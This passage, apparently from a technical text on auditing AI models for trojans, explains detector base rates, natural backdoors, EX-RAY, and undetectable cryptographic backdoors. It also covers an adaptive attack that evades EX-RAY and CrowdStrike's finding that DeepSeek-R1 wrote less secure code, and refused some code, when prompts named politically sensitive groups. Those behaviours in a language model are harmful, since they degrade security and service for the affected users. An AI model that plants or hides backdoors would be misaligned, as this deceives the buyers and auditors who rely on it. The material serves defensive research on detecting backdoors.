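This problem often doesn't show up in published tests because they use about as many trojaned policies as clean ones. With equal numbers, about 95% of the policies flagged by the same test would be trojaned. The IARPA results for shallower networks resemble the example if the detectors made errors equally often on clean and trojaned policies. At the 84% accuracy for deeper networks, only about 5% of flagged policies would be trojaned if trojans were as rare as in the example.

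The share of trojaned policies is usually a guess, and it strongly affects how likely a flagged policy is to be trojaned. If the auditor already has good reason to suspect the supplier and puts the probability of a trojan at 20%, a flag from the same test raises it to 83%. If he thinks only one policy in 10,000 is trojaned, a flag raises the probability to about 0.2%.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few trojans. If 1% of policies are trojaned and a detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate, only 16% of the policies it flags are actually trojaned. Catching every trojan would raise that share to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 49%. But showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean policies with no false alarms. The 50 clean agents per setting in *PolicyCleanse* are too few to rule out even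 the 5% rate in the example.

The same calculation applies to alarms at individual steps. Against one recent attack on Pong, *PolicyGuard* detected 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones. If one step in 100 were triggered, only about 7% of the alarms would be correct. An episode of 200 ordinary steps would produce about 20 false alarms, so the operator couldn't stop the robot at every alarm.

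The auditor needs a second test that distinguishes trojaned policies from fragile ones, because a fragile policy will probably fail the same search again. He could check how specific the reaction is with sham and near-miss versions of the pattern he found, or compare a flagged policy's loss with the worst losses that an equal search finds in clean policies. Suppose this second test keeps 90% of the flagged trojaned policies and clears 90% of the flagged clean ones. About 86 trojaned and 50 clean policies would remain, so the probability of a trojan would rise from 16% to 63%. More than a third of the remaining suppliers would be innocent, but their policies would still have an exploitable weakness, and a buyer might reasonably reject them too.

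## Backdoors that arise without an attacker

Natural backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, can control an untampered model as reliably as an inserted trigger controls a trojaned one. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found one in an ordinary model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the model's classification of 90% of the test reviews.

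Most of the evidence on natural backdoors comes from classifiers, which assign an image or a text to a class. A policy that chooses among a few actions does something similar at each step. Results on classifiers therefore suggest how easily a pattern might push a clean policy towards an action, but not how much return the policy would lose.

### Searching clean models for triggers

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by four properties. The model is accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger sends most inputs to the target class, the same transformation works on all of them, and people still recognise the original class. This definition, like most later definitions of a trojaned policy, can fit an untampered model.

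They downloaded 56 normally trained models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two models that analyse software. They then took 20 kinds of inserted backdoor from the literature and searched the clean models for natural counterparts. For each kind, the search adjusts a trigger to minimise

L(f(g(x)), y_t) + λ · k · [d(g(x), x) / β]ᵇ

Here g adds the trigger to the input x. The first term is small when the model f assigns the result to the target class y_t. The second rises steeply once d, the size of the change, exceeds a limit β, and λ, k and b control how strongly the search penalises large changes. For a patch, d counts the changed pixels, and for a colour filter it measures the change in style. A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the inserted trigger of the same kind.

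The table shows the results for 20 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each figure is the average of the models' best success rates.

| Kind of trigger | Success rate in clean models |
|---|---|
| Half of another image pasted in | 100% |
| Faint change to the whole image | 96% |
| Sunrise colours | 90% |
| Fixed patch | 88% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 86% |
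| Patch that varies with the image | 84% |
| Simulated reflection | 80% |
| Faint stripes | 69% |
| Colour filter | 68% |
| A few pixels chosen for each image | 58% |
| Slight warping | 32% |

Tao and colleagues conclude that every kind of inserted backdoor except warping has a natural counterpart. Their search found 315 natural backdoors across 56 models, with at least one in each model.

The top row is hardly surprising, because an image that is half aeroplane does contain an aeroplane. The rates may also overstate how easy a typical class is to reach, since each is the highest among five or six target classes per model. The patches are more worrying, because one classifier for ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, assigned 94% of the 50,000 validation images to one class when a patch covered 0.9% of the picture.

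A trigger that nobody optimised can also have some natural effect. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) used sunglasses as a trigger for face recognition. Even with no added sunglasses images in the training data, the trigger worked 26% of the time on one network and 16% on another. One reason was that some people in the target class already wore similar glasses.

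For policies, the closest evidence is Korkmaz's finding that shifting the screen by one or two pixels ruined ordinary Pong policies. The shift is fixed and people would barely notice it, so it resembles a natural untargeted trojan. The finding doesn't show that a fixed pattern can make a clean policy choose one particular action. *PolicyCleanse* reported no natural trojans in its clean agents, but its search was short.

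### Triggers that work on several models

To find the cause of natural backdoors, Tao and colleagues optimised triggers against three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tried them on five others with different designs. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time, and even the least transferable changed the predicted class of about half the test images on some models. Tao and colleagues conclude that the training data is the main cause, probably because the models learn the same misleading details from it.

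A matched trigger control can therefore identify many natural triggers, because clean reference models trained on the same data also react to them. But Tao and colleagues used three models at once so that their triggers wouldn't depend on any single model. A trigger optimised against one suspect model would probably transfer less well to others.

### Comparing the trigger with ordinary features

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed a test that examines what a trigger does inside the network. They observed that natural triggers tend to use features of the target class. In one clean ImageNet classifier, a small patch resembling the eye and beak of a junco made the network classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The patch uses features that the network already needs to tell the two birds apart. An inserted trigger, such as a purple polygon on a traffic sign, usually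 relies on other features.

EX-RAY starts with a trigger that another scanner has found. Suppose the trigger moves images from class V to class T. The method then takes these steps:

1. It splits the network at an inner layer. The first part, g, turns an image into a list of activations, and the second part, h, turns the activations into a class.
2. It finds the smallest mask M₁, with a value between 0 and 1 for each group of activations, for which exchanging the masked activations also exchanges the classes:

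   h((1 − M₁) · g(x_V) + M₁ · g(x_T)) = T

   h((1 − M₁) · g(x_T) + M₁ · g(x_V)) = V

3. It finds a second mask, M₂, in the same way, using images of V without the trigger and the same images with it.
4. It calculates the overlap between the masks, Σ min(M₁, M₂) / min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂), and calls the trigger natural if the overlap exceeds a threshold.
5. If the overlap is too small, it tries each mask in the other's place. The trigger still counts as natural if all four exchanges produce the intended class for more than 80% of the images.

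In an invented example with five activations, let M₁ be (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 1). A trigger with the mask (1, 0, 0, 0, 0.8) has an overlap of 1.8/1.8, or 100%, with M₁, so it looks natural. A trigger with the mask (0, 0.2, 1, 1, 0) has an overlap of only 0.2/2.2, or 9%, so it looks inserted.

The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger can succeed by hiding features of V as well as by adding features of T. In one clean model, masks that worked in only one direction shared only one entry, even though the trigger was natural.

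Liu, Shen and colleagues tested EX-RAY on image classifiers from the IARPA programme. They generated the triggers with a scanner called ABS, which they deliberately set to produce many false alarms. The table shows how many models ABS flagged on its own and how many remained flagged after EX-RAY removed the triggers it classified as natural.

| Round and trigger | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
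|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 71% → 88% |
| 2, filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 63% → 87% |
| 3, polygon | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 70% → 87% |
| 3, filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 53% → 81% |
| 4, polygon | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 44% → 86% |
| 4, filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 53% → 81% |

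In the first row, EX-RAY removed 91% of the false alarms but also cleared 56 trojaned models that ABS had caught. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common trojans are. If 1% of models were trojaned, the share of flagged models that were trojaned would rise from about 2% to 17%.

IARPA also ran the combined method on hidden test models. It ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3, with an AUROC of about 0.9 each time, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for ABS alone.

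### Where the feature comparison fails

Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a false positive and a false negative from EX-RAY. In a clean model, two classes of traffic sign looked so similar that almost any small change could turn one into the other. The trigger that ABS found didn't resemble the features that separate the signs, so EX-RAY classified it as inserted. In a trojaned model, the inserted trigger was a red polygon and the two classes differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural.

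An attacker can also try to cause the second error. Liu, Shen and colleagues trained a network to give triggered images activations like those of the target class. At the strongest setting that left the network usable, EX-RAY could detect the trojan only by also wrongly flagging 13 of 20 clean models. That setting reduced the network's accuracy to 82%, from 89% at the weakest setting.

The difficulty of removing a trigger also doesn't reliably reveal its origin. Liu, Shen and colleagues tried to make five clean and five trojaned classifiers unlearn their triggers, and the natural triggers were harder to remove than the inserted ones. But *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reduced the success rates of natural triggers in three clean classifiers from 74–90% to below 0.3%.

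Later work also distinguishes natural from inserted triggers in other kinds of model. *Diff-Cleanse* (2024) searches diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, for triggers that make them produce nearly the same image every time. It treats a plain black image or pure noise as a sign that the trigger is natural. According to *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which covers models that analyse software, natural triggers come from features of the training data, while inserted ones can be meaningless. These differences help against an attacker who uses artificial patterns, but one who chose a black image as the output or an ordinary programming habit as the trigger could make the backdoor look natural.

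The feature comparison might also work for a targeted trojan in a policy, with actions in place of classes. In Breakout, a fake ball that makes the policy move right probably activates the same features as a real ball, while a grey square in the corner probably doesn't. However, Liu, Shen and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and the comparison needs a target action, which an untargeted trojan doesn't have.

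### When the data cannot show who made the trigger

An attacker can choose a trigger that looks like a normal part of the data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the correct labels. Classifiers trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. A dataset that nobody tampered with could also contain cats in hats. Ordinary ImageNet has a similar weakness that nobody planted, since adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier predict "tennis ball".

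Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, an inserted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature, because the defender doesn't know what the data would have looked like without the attack. They support this claim with examples rather than a formal proof, but it is hard to reject. If an honest collector and an attacker could both have produced the same dataset, no one can tell from the dataset alone which of them did.

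A defender can still make progress by adding an assumption. Theirs is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let G(k) be a model's average output on examples with some feature when k training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = G(k + 1) − G(k)

which is the effect of adding one more example. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated these strengths by training 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then removed the images most likely to carry the strongest feature, usually 10% of the dataset, and trained again. Across eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images rose from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

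The assumption failed at first for one attack that poisoned 5% of the images. Half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was near zero. Using random subsets of 30% of the dataset solved the problem. The method can also remove innocent images if the strongest feature in the dataset is a natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because such a feature would be a more effective trigger than the attacker's own.

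The baseline condition avoids this limit by using information from outside the suspect's dataset. A classifier trained on the original cat pictures wouldn't learn the planted link between hats and cats, so comparing it with the suspect would reveal the effect of the pasted hats. The tennis ball would affect both classifiers. The comparison works only if somebody knows that the reference classifier's training data is clean.

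### When the difference is too hard to find

A backdoored classifier can also differ from a clean one in ways that no practical test will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two such results. Both assume that the examiner has limited computing power and that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

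If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient examiner, by trying inputs, can find even one on which the original and backdoored versions differ. This result doesn't cover examiners who can look inside the classifier.

The other result holds even when examiners can see the whole network and its training data, but it applies only to two simple learning methods based on random features. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems used in cryptography and statistics are hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one.

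Neither proof deals with rewards or sequences of actions. But a policy that chooses between two actions from a single observation is formally a classifier, so the result for outside examiners seems to apply to it. If so, an auditor could search such a policy indefinitely without being able to rule out a backdoor. The result for examiners who see the weights doesn't cover the deep networks in most current policies, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

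These limits apply to an examiner who lacks the attacker's secret key. A researcher who has the key can produce triggered inputs and compare how the suspect and clean classifiers respond. A buyer can reduce the risk without detecting a backdoor, either by verifying the whole training process, including its random numbers, or by averaging the classifier's outputs over noisy copies of each input. Averaging blocks changes much smaller than the noise, but more noise makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare for it.

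### References that share the poison

References can inherit a trojan from a shared dataset as well as from a shared source model. A published dataset poisoned by *BAFFLE*, for example, could affect both the suspect and the references. In an invented example, a trigger lowers the suspect's return from 98 to 35 and the references' average return from 97 to 36. D is 2 points and the baseline condition fails by a wide margin, so the planted trojan looks like ordinary fragility. Training more references on the same data with different seeds wouldn't help.

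An auditor can narrow down the source by training a second group of references on data collected independently.

| References trained on the suspect's dataset | References trained on independent data | Likely source of the reaction |
|---|---|---|
| React | React | The task, the network design or a bias in both datasets |
| React | Don't react | Something in the suspect's dataset, planted or accidental |
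| Don't react | Don't react | The suspect's own training run, or later changes to its weights |

When a policy learns by acting, its training data comes from the simulator, so the second group needs a simulator from another source. A new run of the same simulator could contain the same tampering.

### Evidence of intent

These comparisons can locate the cause of a reaction, but they can't show whether somebody intended it. A dataset may link a pattern to an action because an attacker inserted the link, or because of how the people who collected the data happened to work.

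Inspecting the data is most useful when the attack left false information in it. If the supplier has kept the training episodes of a Breakout policy, an auditor can replay them in a trusted copy of the game and recalculate the rewards. Rewards that are wrong only when a grey square is in the corner suggest an attack, because a software fault is unlikely to produce that pattern. This check would miss an attack like the pasted hats, where every label is correct. Automatic methods that look for unusual training examples also have limits. According to *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), two well-known ones need the poisoned dataset itself and assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster or stand out as outliers.

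Training records can help when the data looks normal. If they show that the hats were added in one upload, long after the cat pictures, the auditor knows whom to ask about them. Records of the reward code, random seeds and saved versions of the policy can also reveal a change made after training. But a dishonest supplier can falsify records, so an auditor has to check them against other evidence.

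Independent retraining provides such a check. If the auditor repeats the recorded procedure with the same data, code and seed, the new policy should closely match the one the supplier delivered. A large mismatch means that the records are wrong or incomplete, or that the computer systems differ in a way that affects training. A match doesn't prove that the policy is clean, because retraining on the same poisoned data can reproduce the backdoor. It would also reproduce the tampered random numbers in the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues, so the auditor should also retrain with his own random numbers.

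Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone can potentially exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example, while exploiting their backdoors requires a secret key. If one person can produce inputs that control a policy and nobody else can find any despite a serious search, an accident of training is a poor explanation.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

A study of DeepSeek-R1 shows how a trigger-like reaction can occur without clear evidence of a planted trojan. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this widely used language model in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether adding politically sensitive words to the instructions, unrelated to the programming task, affected the security of the code the model wrote. The security company combined 50 tasks with 121 versions of the background instructions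 and sent each combination five times.

With no trigger words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable. The rate rose to 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. If both figures come from 250 independent responses, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. That is weak evidence on its own, because chance alone would produce three or four such differences in 120 comparisons. The stronger evidence is that CrowdStrike found significant increases for several related topics, including the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

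Another language model graded the code. It identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 responses that a person also checked. But if the graded responses mentioned Tibet, the word might have affected the grader too.

CrowdStrike also tested two open models from Western companies. It reports how often they wrote vulnerable code without the trigger words, but not with them, so D can't be calculated for code security. The comparison is clearer for refusals, where DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time and the Western models almost always wrote it. In a separate test, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a website for a Uyghur group with no working login protection. A football fan club's website, which served as a rough sham trigger, had much less severe flaws.

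CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate these topics with negative qualities, which affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. The refusals could be an intended result of the same training even if the insecure code is an accident.

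A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed the same bias, often more strongly. Using that model as a reference would make DeepSeek-R1's reaction look normal, because the smaller model learned from DeepSeek-R1. A better reference would be a copy of DeepSeek-R1 trained without the political material. If that copy wrote equally secure code with and without the trigger words, the political training would be the likely cause. Only DeepSeek's records could show whether anyone intended the effect.
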